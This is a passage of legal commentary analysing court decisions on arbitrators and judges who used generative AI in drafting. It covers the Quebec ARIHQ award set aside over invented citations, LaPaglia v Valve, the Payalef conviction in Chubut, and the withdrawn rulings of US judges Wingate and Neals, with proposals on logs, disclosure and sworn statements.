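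Osman and ARIHQ applied to set the award aside in early November, just inside the three-month limit. They argued first that the 90-day clause was contrary to public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code doesn't allow contracts to change the legal limitation period, which was three years here. Sheehan answered that even if Jeanniot had misread the Code, a court can't set an award aside for an error of law. He also found that the result didn't conflict with public policy. In 2012 the province's Court of Appeal had enforced a clause that gave a contractor 120 days to notify a claim. It reasoned that such a clause doesn't shorten the limitation period, because the right to sue arises only once the contractor has given proper notice.

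### Five footnotes

The applicants' second argument was that Jeanniot had delegated part of his decision to a generative AI tool. Their evidence was five footnotes, most of them about forfeiture (losing a right by missing a deadline).

| Source cited | Jeanniot's point | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Article by Frédéric Bachand, 2016 | Limitation is a matter of public policy, forfeiture one of freedom of contract | Nobody could find the article |
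| Montreal and its blue-collar union, Court of Appeal, 2005 | Clear and reasonable forfeiture clauses are valid | The reference number belongs to another decision |
| Groleau and Yellow Pages, Superior Court, 2011 | Parties may lawfully create a forfeiture by contract | The number belongs to another decision |
| Tremblay and a school board, Court of Appeal, 2002 | A forfeiture clause is not a limitation period | The number belongs to another decision |
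| CHU Ste-Justine arbitration, 2018 | An arbitrator had accepted a 30-day limit in a contract | Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that there is no such award |

The last reference resembles that of a real decision, *Sonin v Concordia University* (2017), in which a labour tribunal dismissed an employee's complaint because it came after a 30-day deadline. The Labour Code set that deadline, so the decision would not have supported Jeanniot's point about contracts. Commentators count the sources differently for this reason. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* lists six bad authorities, including the labour decision, although Sheehan quoted only five footnotes.

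The health authority argued that without an expert witness the court should not find that Jeanniot had used AI, or even that the cases did not exist. Sheehan disagreed, because the applicants had to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities and anyone could see that the reference numbers led to unrelated decisions. Russia had less success in the Yukos case, even with evidence from two linguists.

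### From AI use to a procedural fault

Sheehan accepted the authority's point that the use of AI is not a ground for setting aside an award under Article 646 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure. But failure to follow the agreed arbitral procedure is a ground, and it applies to the deliberations as well as the hearing. The departure must be serious enough to call the integrity of the process into question. If it is, the court weighs the nature of the fault, the harm to the process and the effect on the award.

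Sheehan concluded that the agreed procedure required the chosen arbitrator to write the decision without delegating it to third parties. He relied on the parties' choice of arbitrator, the value of writing reasons, the secrecy of deliberation and the need for public confidence in arbitration. The argument from the parties' choice was a little weaker than usual, since they had only ten names to choose from. On the value of writing reasons, he also cited the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Baker* (1999).

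Taken literally, this would rule out a first draft like the one Milo wrote for Reynolds in South Africa. But Sheehan added that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and help with translation or citations, and that decision-makers may consult colleagues. He cited *Khan v College of Physicians & Surgeons of Ontario*, a 1992 decision of Ontario's Court of Appeal, for the limits on such help. Other people may take part in drafting, but the decision-maker must keep responsibility for it, so that nobody could conclude that a third party had taken control of the reasons or been given the task of writing them. Because this test depends partly on appearances, it is easier to fail than the English or Dutch tests.

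Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, takes the stricter view. She writes that decision-makers may not delegate the writing of reasons to anyone, including lawyers and tribunal staff, and that Sheehan has extended this rule to AI. Her reading fits his conclusion about who must write the decision, but it is harder to reconcile with his use of *Khan* or his later remark that an award drafted with the help of AI need not be set aside. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) puts more weight on review, and compares an AI draft to an assistant's draft that no responsible arbitrator would sign without careful reading. That reading is probably closer to what Sheehan meant.

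### Whose justification?

Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool, but he listed several risks, including that computer programs cannot exercise discretion because they follow set logic to a predetermined result. That describes older software better than language models, and it is hard to reconcile with his next point, that AI reproduces whatever is statistically most likely. The discretion point had little effect on the outcome, because the applicants' case rested on the invented sources.

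He thought the dangers were greater for decision-makers than for lawyers and quoted Richard Re's article *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) to explain why. Re distinguishes whether a decision can be justified at all from "whether the deciding court itself has adduced an acceptable justification". He writes that a decision without reasons seems unsettling even if one of the parties or an outside commentator could supply good ones.

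Re's distinction helps to explain how Sheehan could find the result defensible and still set the award aside. The health authority could defend the 90-day clause with the Court of Appeal's 2012 decision, but Jeanniot had relied on cases that did not exist. But the quoted passage mostly describes what people commonly think about judicial opinions, so it supports a point about legitimacy better than it supports a legal rule. Sheehan turned for a rule to the Canadian Judicial Council, which bars judges from delegating decisions to computer programs. Quebec's courts have since issued similar joint guidelines, as Saint-Arnaud (2026) reports in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*.

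The health authority cited two precedents, *Haghshenas* (2023) and *Pjetracaj* (2025), in which Canada's Federal Court rejected complaints that the immigration department had acted unfairly because its officers used software called Chinook. Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made the decision. According to the department, Chinook is an Excel-based tool that displays an applicant's information more conveniently and contains no AI or decision-making algorithm. The distinction is sound, since software that rearranges a file does not supply the law. But the Federal Court had evidence about who decided, whereas Sheehan had to infer this from Jeanniot's footnotes.

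### Delegation or carelessness?

The five sources were the only ones Jeanniot had cited for his own analysis; the others appeared in his summary of the parties' positions. Because all five were invented, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

The footnotes leave little doubt that an AI tool produced the citations and that Jeanniot did not check them. They are much weaker evidence that the tool wrote the rest of the award or chose the outcome. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told the journal *Global Arbitration Review* that he had drafted the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted not checking them but said he had relied on the tool in good faith.

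Some details in the award fit this account. The passages that Sheehan quotes misspell Bachand's name and give a plural subject a singular verb, mistakes that language models rarely make. But three consecutive paragraphs of the analysis mostly describe what the invented cases supposedly held. If the tool supplied the content of those paragraphs, it wrote part of the reasons, whatever Jeanniot intended.

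In Gowling WLG's reading, the court concluded from the 100% failure rate that Jeanniot had gone beyond using AI as an aid. But a single request to an unreliable tool, made after he had finished the draft, could have produced all five false citations, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

The same reasoning could also justify setting aside an award written without AI. Suppose the turbine arbitrator asks a junior lawyer for precedents on late notice, the junior makes up five, and the arbitrator copies them into the award unread. The arbitrator has accepted someone else's account of the law without reviewing it, as Jeanniot did. An arbitrator who reads a real precedent and misunderstands it has still done the work personally, though badly, and Quebec courts do not set aside awards for such errors, even if the legal basis is weak.

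"Delegation" in this judgment therefore seems to mean relying on unreviewed work for something central to the decision. Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026) similarly describes the fault as a failure to verify AI-generated legal reasoning. Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, also read the inference cautiously, saying Sheehan found that Jeanniot had either relied on an outside tool without adequate checks or otherwise not fully engaged in the reasoning. Like the Secretary of Agriculture in *Morgan*, an arbitrator can fail in this way even if nobody else chose the outcome.

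That narrower finding is well supported. Wolters Kluwer's commentary goes further and calls the document an "AI-drafted award", which the evidence does not establish.

Under the narrower finding, however, losing parties could try to get the appeal on the law that the Code denies them by relabelling legal mistakes as delegation, since many such mistakes come from inadequate checking. The extreme facts of *ARIHQ* provide some protection, because every source was false. An award that rested on four real precedents and one invented one would be harder to decide.

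The applicants could have avoided most of this difficulty by keeping their argument that Jeanniot had denied them a fair hearing, which they withdrew in court. A court could set the award aside on that ground without deciding who wrote it, and Mayer Brown considers such a challenge possible in England. Authorities that neither side had raised were part of the reason the award in *DJO v DJP* was set aside. If Jeanniot had shown the parties his five sources, their lawyers could have discovered the problem in minutes.

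### Would checking have changed the result?

Sheehan dealt with materiality in two short paragraphs. Since the invented decisions were central to Jeanniot's reasoning, a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led him to reconsider. This justified the conclusion that the fault had probably affected the result significantly.

The second step does not follow from the first, because what a party could reasonably think is different from what would probably have happened. Sheehan had already cited real authority for enforcing notice clauses. If Jeanniot had looked for genuine cases, he might have found the 2012 decision and still dismissed the claim, citing real cases.

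Other parts of the judgment contain a better argument for materiality, which Sheehan did not use. Jeanniot treated the 90-day clause as a forfeiture created by contract, and the invented sources supported him. But Sheehan had observed earlier, when discussing public policy, that only legislation can create a forfeiture and that this deadline was not a forfeiture. It was valid only as a condition Osman had to meet before suing. Jeanniot had therefore misclassified the clause, and he would probably have learned this from real cases.

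The category could have mattered because the Court of Appeal's 2012 decision recognises that, exceptionally, the other side's conduct can waive a notice requirement. Osman might have tried to show such a waiver, though the demand for written consent to any extension would have been an obstacle. Sheehan also noted a submission that another arbitration on the same question had ended differently. All this makes the outcome less certain than it looks from the dates, though it doesn't show that Osman would have won. Sheehan may have left the point unaddressed because he was not allowed to judge the merits.

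The same award might survive in some other countries. In England, as Mayer Brown explains, the challenge could fail if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations. In Germany, the test is whether the fault "presumably" affected the award, according to Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*. Sheehan's second paragraph comes close to that test.

French law requires the arbitrator to be a natural person. Mayer Brown suggests that a party there could have an award annulled by showing that AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator, determined the outcome or influenced the deliberations. If a French court believed Jeanniot's account, it would be hard to prove that AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator or determined the outcome.

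### The limits of the ruling

Sheehan stated that a court does not have to set aside an award just because it contains false references or because the arbitrator used AI to help draft it. The use might be minimal or concern a less important issue, and the weighing could then lead the court to uphold the award.

He also left open what would happen where a court has wider powers. On an appeal or judicial review, a court might uphold a decision that was correct or reasonable despite a procedural fault, but Sheehan could only leave the award in place or cancel it. As with the copying in *DJO v DJP* and *Cojocaru*, the same invented footnotes could therefore be enough to overturn an award but not a judge's ruling.

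According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, if Jeanniot had verified the authorities, his use of AI in drafting would not by itself have justified setting the award aside. That is probably right if he had only asked for citations. But an arbitrator could have an AI tool write the entire award, check that every case it cites supports the point, and sign without having thought about which side should win.

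Schafler and colleagues ask whether an award based on AI work alone would be lawful if all its sources were real, and suspect that nobody would find out. On Sheehan's reasoning it should not be lawful, because the parties' choice of arbitrator and the value of writing reasons matter even when the citations are accurate. But without invented citations, the losing party would have almost no evidence to show a court. Such evidence will become rarer as AI tools invent fewer cases, even if arbitrators review drafts no more carefully than before.

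Confidentiality raises a related problem of proof. Schafler and colleagues point out that it was unclear which tool had produced the citations, what terms governed its use, and whether anyone had entered the parties' information into it. Asking Jeanniot might have intruded on the secrecy of his deliberations. They too suggest that parties consider an early procedural order on AI.

Arbitration Matters' *Québec* argues that, because Sheehan relied so heavily on the parties' choice of decision-maker, parties who expressly agreed to let AI decide would have very little room to challenge the award on this ground. That seems right about the agreed procedure. But Sheehan's other arguments, about the discipline of writing reasons and public confidence, would still count against the arrangement, and he did not say whether the parties can waive these concerns.

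### What Jeanniot left undone

The verdict on several of the seven tasks depends on whether one accepts Sheehan's inference or Jeanniot's explanation.

| Task | On Sheehan's findings | On Jeanniot's account |
|---|---|---|
| Know the record | No finding | Kept |
| Frame the issues | No separate finding | Kept, though he put the clause in the wrong category |
| Weigh the evidence | No finding | Kept |
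| Choose the outcome | Delegated, at least in part | Kept |
| Form the reasons | Delegated | Kept, with authorities added by the tool |
| Check the sources | Not done | Not done |
| Sign and answer for the result | Signed without reviewing the result | Signed in reliance on the service |

In both columns, he did not check the sources, which damaged his reasons even on his own account. He had told the parties, without any basis, that the courts supported his view of the clause. Reynolds was able to describe his work on Milo's draft to the court, but Sheehan's judgment mentions no evidence from Jeanniot about how he wrote the award. Such evidence might have led to a finding of carelessness instead of delegation, but Sheehan would still have had to decide whether an arbitrator may base an award entirely on law that nobody has checked.

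Sheehan gave the parties 60 days, until late June 2026, to choose a new arbitrator. There appears to be no public report of an appeal. The new arbitrator has to consider the same clause and dates, and could lawfully dismiss Osman's claim again.

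## LaPaglia v Valve and the Payalef case: can a court look behind the reasons?

John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award that he believed ChatGPT had written. Unlike the losing side in *ARIHQ*, he could not show that the arbitrator's sources did not exist. In the Argentine province of Chubut, a criminal judge left a chatbot's words in a judgment, revealing that he had used AI. Nobody could tell what he had used it for, and two courts disagreed about whether that mattered.

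### An award finished before a holiday

LaPaglia buys computer games on Steam, Valve's online store. He claimed that Valve's monopoly had raised the prices he paid and that the company had sold him a defective game. In December 2024 Michael Saydah, an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association, heard his case together with the cases of 22 other customers. The hearing took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. Saydah ruled for Valve.

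In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), gave the court three reasons to set the award aside. Two were conventional: that LaPaglia had not agreed to combine his case with the others, and that Saydah had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. The third was that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI and so exceeded his powers under the Federal Arbitration Act. The table lists the evidence for the third reason, with an innocent explanation for each item.

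| Evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| During a break, Saydah said he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about his aviation club | People use ChatGPT for small writing jobs without using it for their main work |
| He wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos Islands | Many arbitrators have deadlines |
| He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last briefs, over Christmas and New Year | Two pages a day is feasible, and he could have started before the briefs arrived |
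| The award made statements about the games industry that were not in the record | He could have looked them up or relied on what he thought he knew |
| ChatGPT thought that AI had written one of the paragraphs | ChatGPT was guessing |

The statements from outside the record are the best of this evidence. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with "more mature content like horror elements". This may well be true, because users publish their own games on Roblox and some of the most popular are horror games, but Morrow called it a typical AI error, saying Roblox is a children's game with no horror in it. Another was that Sony and Microsoft had formed a cloud-gaming partnership "just last year", when they had announced it in 2019. That error probably came from an old text, but either a language model trained on old articles or a person copying from one could have made it.

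LaPaglia could have complained about these statements without mentioning AI, since he never had a chance to answer them. He could also have raised an omission without mentioning AI. Saydah heard evidence about the defective game, but according to Morrow the award did not address that claim. Morrow blamed this on the combination of 23 cases. The omission also suggests that, whoever wrote the award, nobody checked it against a list of the claims.

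### Asking ChatGPT who wrote it

A law clerk working for LaPaglia's counsel gave ChatGPT the paragraph about Roblox and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisations suggested AI.

This proves very little. ChatGPT cannot look up what it has written for other users, so it could only judge the paragraph's style. The faults it listed are at least as common in hurried human writing. A chatbot may also change its answer if someone rewords the question, and the clerk had picked a paragraph that already looked suspicious.

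Nobody in the case knew how often ChatGPT is wrong about whether AI wrote a text, so it is unclear how much weight its answer deserves. Suppose that AI wrote 20 out of 100 paragraphs, and that a chatbot correctly identifies 80% of those but also attributes 30% of the human paragraphs to AI. It would flag 16 AI paragraphs and 24 human ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Russia's linguists in the Yukos case at least compared the awards with writing by each of the suspected authors. Even a perfect detector would have shown only whether AI worded the paragraph about Roblox, but LaPaglia needed to show that Saydah had not decided the case.

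Valve replied that the ChatGPT exchange was LaPaglia's only evidence, which unfairly understated the rest of the petition. Valve also pointed out, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* reports, that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for citing cases that AI had invented, and that the petition itself quoted an 1853 Virginia decision for words that do not appear in it. (The blog traced them to an editor's note in an old printed volume.) Sarah Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that Valve added that humans also write oddly and get facts wrong, and that neither fault is enough to set an award aside.

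Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding any of this. LaPaglia had relied on the federal courts' power to hear disputes between citizens of different states, which requires more than $75,000 to be at stake, and his claim did not meet that threshold.

The dismissal left open an argument based on *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), which Morrow cited. In that case, a federal appeals court set aside an award because one arbitrator was an impostor who lacked the required qualifications. The court reasoned that there was "simply no way to determine" whether the impostor had influenced the others. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a challenger would not have to show what the tool had contributed. But LaPaglia could not prove that Saydah had used AI on the award at all, whereas the impostor in *Move* was known to have sat on the tribunal.

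### A chatbot's line in a criminal judgment

On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, convicted Raúl Payalef of stealing 2,000 pesos and US$400 from a flat in Esquel, a town in Chubut, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case rested largely on security-camera footage. A police officer who studied it said he recognised Payalef, and an expert compared it with photographs of Payalef and his car. The defence objected that it had never seen formal records of how the police copied the footage, and that the expert's report was not dated the day he was supposed to do the work.

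Richeri announced his verdict orally, saying he had found both pieces of evidence valid, and gave written reasons later. Section IV of the judgment rejected the defence's objections. Directly above it was this line, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

Two months before the conviction, the province's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had adopted rules on AI in Acuerdo Plenario 5435/2025, published as *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2025). The directives let judges and staff use generative AI to summarise information and to produce ideas or drafts. Trained professionals must review all of its output before using it in a case, and users must protect personal data. The directives forbid anyone to delegate a judicial decision to an automatic system. They do not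 expressly require a judge to keep the instructions given to the tool or to mention the tool in the judgment.

### The appeal court: reasons that nobody can trace

Payalef's lawyer appealed on the evidence and the sentence but did not mention AI. The three appeal judges noticed the line while checking Richeri's reasons for accepting the evidence. They annulled the conviction of their own motion in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025).

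Each judge wrote separately. Martín Zacchino accepted that the line alone was not enough, since the directives allow judges to use AI. But he could not tell whether the tool had tidied up Richeri's ruling or worked out the legal answer itself. Re-editing may be harmless, but removing the citations hid where the reasoning came from, and copying and pasting made it impossible to separate Richeri's words from the tool's.

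Hernán Dal Verme reached the same result by relying on the duty to give reasons. Under Chubut's code, bare assertion cannot replace reasons, and he thought that reasons of unknown origin were no better. He asked whether the tool had information about Payalef's earlier convictions, which might have biased its assessment of the evidence, and the defence had no way to find out. He also checked whether the oral verdict contained reasons that could replace the written ones, but found only the conclusion.

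Carina Estefanía went furthest. She thought Richeri had probably delegated the decision, violating the right to be tried by a judge appointed in advance by law. She noted that section IV named people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had entered their names into the tool. In her view, judges must record in the judgment what help they asked AI for, although that goes beyond the text of the directives. She admitted that without the leftover line, the court would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI.

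The judges did not think they could answer the defence's objections themselves. Payalef was entitled to a decision and then a review of it, and if section IV did not count as a decision, their answer would have been the first decision rather than a review. They ordered a new trial before another judge and barred the prosecution from showing the footage, which it had failed to play at the first trial. They also referred Richeri's conduct to the high court.

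The weak step in this reasoning is concluding that a ruling has no valid reasons because we cannot tell who reasoned. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, points out that clerks often draft judgments and appeal courts do not annul them on the ground that the clerk's share cannot be traced. He argues that authorship matters less than whether anyone can verify that the judge exercised critical control. With clerks, the signs of this control are indirect: the judgment fits the facts and the court's earlier decisions, it contains no gross errors, and the judge can explain it aloud if asked.

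Section IV does poorly on those signs. It describes the footage as evidence that had been "presented and reproduced", but nobody had played it at the trial. Zacchino mentioned this only in a footnote. The section's last paragraph also reads as if Richeri weighed the evidence first and decided afterwards whether it was admissible. These faults are visible in the text, and they would have been a firmer basis for the decision than the open question of how Richeri had used the tool.

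Other evidence supports Richeri. He had announced the outcome, including his ruling on the two pieces of evidence, before he issued the written judgment. The word "re-edited" implies an earlier version of section IV, though nobody knows who or what wrote it. So he may well have chosen the outcome himself and used the tool for the written reasons. Of the seven tasks, forming the reasons and checking the text against the record are the most in doubt.

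### The high court: only the reasons count

The prosecutors took the case to the high court, which reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* rests on four main points:

- Chubut's code allows a court to annul a judgment only if a fault substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete prejudice. Uncertainty about how the judge prepared the judgment is neither.
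- An appeal court reviews the reasons that the judge expressed, asking whether they are rational, sufficient and consistent. Consulting books, colleagues or software belongs to the judge's own intellectual work, which the judge does not have to document.
- The AI directives are binding, and a judge who ignores them breaches an official duty. But they do not create new grounds for annulling a judgment.
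- Deliberation is secret. Judges who had to account for every source they used or discarded would lose some of their independence.

The appeal court should therefore have accepted that the decision and its reasons were Richeri's. The high court sent the case back to the Esquel court for different judges to decide the objections the defence had actually made.

The high court was right that not knowing what the tool did does not prove that it replaced the judge. Argentine courts seem to be settling on a similar approach to lawyers. In August 2026, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported that a criminal appeal court in Morón had refused to treat a lawyer's use of AI as a separate ground of nullity. The consequences depended on whether the lawyer's arguments were adequate and whether anyone had suffered prejudice.

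The high court required human control to be "real, critical and prior" to the judgment, but it also held that nobody may examine the deliberation in which the judge exercises that control. It did not explain how a defendant could show prejudice if the judge had in fact left the reasoning to a tool, and it did not discuss the mistake about the footage. In practice, the defendant can rely only on errors in the text, which a good enough tool will not make.

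There appears to be no public report of what the reconstituted Esquel court did with Payalef's appeal, or of any disciplinary decision about Richeri's use of AI. Guajardo's *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (2026) reports that he was still trying criminal cases in September 2026. In November the provincial council that disciplines judges shelved a separate complaint against him. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) lists charges over matters such as selling courses online and posts on social media, but none over the AI-assisted judgment.

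### The Secretary's desk

The U.S. Supreme Court had faced the same tension in the *Morgan* cases. In 1936 it held that the Secretary of Agriculture could not fix the stockyard agents' fees without considering the evidence, so the lower court had to find out what he had considered.

The answer, as the Supreme Court described it in 1938, was unimpressive. The Secretary had read parts of the large record on his desk to get a sense of it, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. The Court declined to judge whether he had given the case enough thought, saying that courts should not "probe the mental processes" of an official who has given the hearing that the law requires.

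The Court still struck down the order, because the hearing had been unfair. The officials who argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, and the Secretary adopted them with few changes. The agents never had a proper chance to see or answer the findings. The Court could establish all this without deciding what the Secretary had been thinking.

The Secretary made a new order, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at length in court about how he had studied the record and what his subordinates had told him. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the lower court should not have allowed this. Nobody may question a judge in that way, and he thought that an official with a similar task deserved the same respect. The Court recognised an exception in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), but where the official has made formal findings,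 the challenger must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". A chatbot phrase left in a ruling looks more like carelessness than either of these.

The official therefore has a duty to consider the evidence, but under the 1941 rule a losing party can hardly ever ask whether the official did so, for good reason. Without the rule, any loser with enough money could have the judge questioned about how they reached the decision, and judges would decide cases with that cross-examination in mind. People are also poor witnesses to their own reasoning, especially months later.

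The rule was easier to accept when reasons were hard to write. A detailed judgment that dealt with the evidence was fairly good proof that somebody had thought about the case, even if a clerk had done some of the thinking. AI tools can now write competent reasons for either side in minutes, so a sound text is much weaker evidence that the person who signed it thought about the case. Reviewing only the text therefore does less to enforce the duty to deliberate than it used to.

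The difficulty is worse in arbitration. Payalef could still ask the new appeal judges to find that the evidence did not support his conviction, so bad reasons might be corrected whoever had written them. LaPaglia had no appeal on the merits. If a court that may not review an award's reasons also refuses to examine how they were produced, it can enforce the duty to deliberate only when the arbitrator makes an obvious mistake.

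### Logs

Dal Verme quoted with approval a proposal by two Argentine authors, Pastore and Stegmayer, that every use of AI in a criminal case should be recorded in the case file, along with whether the human accepted the result. In Payalef's case, a saved conversation would probably have answered Zacchino's question by showing whether Richeri had pasted in his own ruling for editing or had asked the tool whether the evidence was valid.

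Logs are not always so informative. In October 2026 the Santiago Court of Appeal in Chile issued a ruling in a debt case with the instructions to its AI tool still in the text. La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026) quotes the instructions, which gave the tool the role of an appeal judge drafting the reasoning of a judgment and listed "rejecting" and "granting" the appeal as alternatives in brackets. They do not show whether the human judges had already chosen between the two, and no log can show how carefully a judge read the tool's answer.

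The high court's argument about secrecy is strongest against disclosing logs of a judge's exchanges with an AI tool. A judge who asks a tool for the best case for acquittal, and then convicts, has deliberated well. If the parties could read the exchange, one of them would quote it on appeal, and judges would soon stop asking such questions.

This is a good reason to withhold the logs from the parties, but not to destroy them. A court could store them under seal and let a reviewing judge open them only if the judgment contains clear signs of unreviewed AI output, such as invented sources or a chatbot's remarks. This would do very little harm to the judge's independence. A judge who types questions into a commercial chatbot has already shared part of the deliberation with a company. The practical problems are greater, since a judge can always use a private phone and leave no official record.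 Dergarabedian (2026), in *La IA llega a los tribunales argentinos sin reglas claras de auditoría*, reports experts' warnings about the obstacles courts face in putting their AI rules into practice.

### Disclosure and sworn statements

Disclosing AI use intrudes less on deliberation, because a judge can name the tool and the task without explaining the decision. La Pampa, another Argentine province, adopted a protocol in October 2026 that requires judges and officials to identify documents they prepare with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026).

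A litigant would learn almost nothing from a general label if most rulings carried it. In Río Negro, just north of Chubut, the administrative courts used AI assistance for 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings (79%) in the first half of 2026, as BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports. It would be more useful to say that a tool had summarised the witness statements, or had drafted the section on the camera footage from the judge's notes.

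Since the high court's ruling, judges in Chubut can admit to using AI without fearing that the admission alone will undo their judgments. But if they don't disclose it and someone finds out, they face at most disciplinary action.

Sworn statements have often decided disputes about human assistants. The courts in *P v Q* and *Total Support Management* relied on the arbitrators' own accounts of their work. A statement can respect the secrecy of deliberation if it covers only what the decision-maker did, such as reading the record, reaching a view before asking for a draft, and opening the sources. But a person who signs an award without thinking can sign a statement just as easily, and a court will rarely allow cross-examination about it. A statement made after a challenge is also self-serving. Requiring every judge or arbitrator to sign one with the decision might work better, because they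 would know in advance what they would have to swear to, though the statement could become boilerplate within a year.

If a decision-maker made a dated record of the outcome and the main reasons before asking for a draft, it would be harder to fake afterwards. In a criminal court the oral verdict can serve as this record, and because it is public, it reveals nothing confidential. If Richeri had spent two minutes explaining aloud why he accepted the footage and the expert's report, Dal Verme would have had the independent reasons he looked for and could have compared them with section IV. Arbitrators do not usually give oral decisions, but the arbitrator in the turbine dispute could lodge a sealed one-page note with the institution before opening any draft. A court would need to see the note only if someone later produced real evidence that the arbitrator had left the decision to the tool.

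## Judges who used AI in their own rulings

In July 2025, two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants found serious errors in them. Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked each judge whether AI was responsible. In October, each replied that someone on his staff had used it.

### How the errors got in

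Judge Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors an appeal court later found in the order. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

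In his letter, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check. This early draft went onto the docket by mistake without that review. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

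Wingate did not say whether he had read the draft before it appeared under his name. If he had, he missed that it named 11 people who were not involved in the case. If he hadn't, the order blocking a state law was not a judge's decision in any useful sense, although he may already have told the clerk what result he wanted.

Neals had refused to dismiss a class action by investors against CorMedix, a drug company. A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research, and the opinion contained quotations that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). FedScoop adds that the intern had no permission to use the tool and told nobody. CorMedix's lawyer spotted the errors. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals filed a corrected opinion in late August, again refusing to dismiss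 the case.

Wingate and Neals each relied on a person who had relied on an AI tool, whereas the arbitrators in the disputes over tribunal secretaries relied on a person who had studied the file. A judge usually trusts a clerk's summary because the clerk has read the documents. If the clerk gave that job to a tool, the judge may be trusting a summary of documents that no human has read, and have no reason to suspect it.

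### "Clerical" mistakes

Mississippi's lawyers pointed out the errors in Wingate's order two days after he issued it. The court took the order off the docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. The state asked to have the original put back on the record, but Wingate refused. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he called the mistakes clerical, relied on a rule that lets courts correct such mistakes, and told the parties that no further explanation was warranted. He explained the errors only when a senator asked.

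In the letter, Wingate said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in "core legal reasoning". That may fairly describe the wrong party names. It does not fit the invented quotations from the law, because the case was about what the law prohibits. Nor does it fit the claim about cancelled programmes, which concerned the harm the law was doing.

The replacement order also contained a false citation, to a 1974 appeal decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Mississippi Today searched for the case that same month and could not find it. Wingate had explained the first order by saying it missed the normal review. Either the replacement missed that review too, even though everyone in chambers knew there was a problem, or the review did not catch an invented case. His letter came three months after the newspaper's report and did not mention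 *Cousins*.

### Second clerks, printed cases and a ban

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print all the cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins*, which does not exist. The second clerk would still have to catch the missing declarations and the false quotations from the statute by comparing the draft with the case file and the law. Both measures apply to staff before the judge sees the draft, and neither requires him to form a view of the case before reading the draft.

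Neals had already banned generative AI in his chambers, but only verbally. He has now put the ban in writing. The rule is clear but hard to apply when ordinary legal software contains AI. Wingate mentioned in a footnote that his chambers' citation checker has AI built in. A ban can also encourage staff to hide their AI use, and a judge who believes nobody is using AI has less reason to look for its typical mistakes.

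The federal courts' administrators sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after both rulings were withdrawn. As the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) described it to Grassley, the guidance:

- cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases;
- recommends "extreme caution" with novel legal questions;
- recommends that users independently verify everything the tool produces;
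- reminds users, and those who approve the use of AI, that they are accountable for the work; and
- asks users to consider whether to disclose the use of AI, and to whom.

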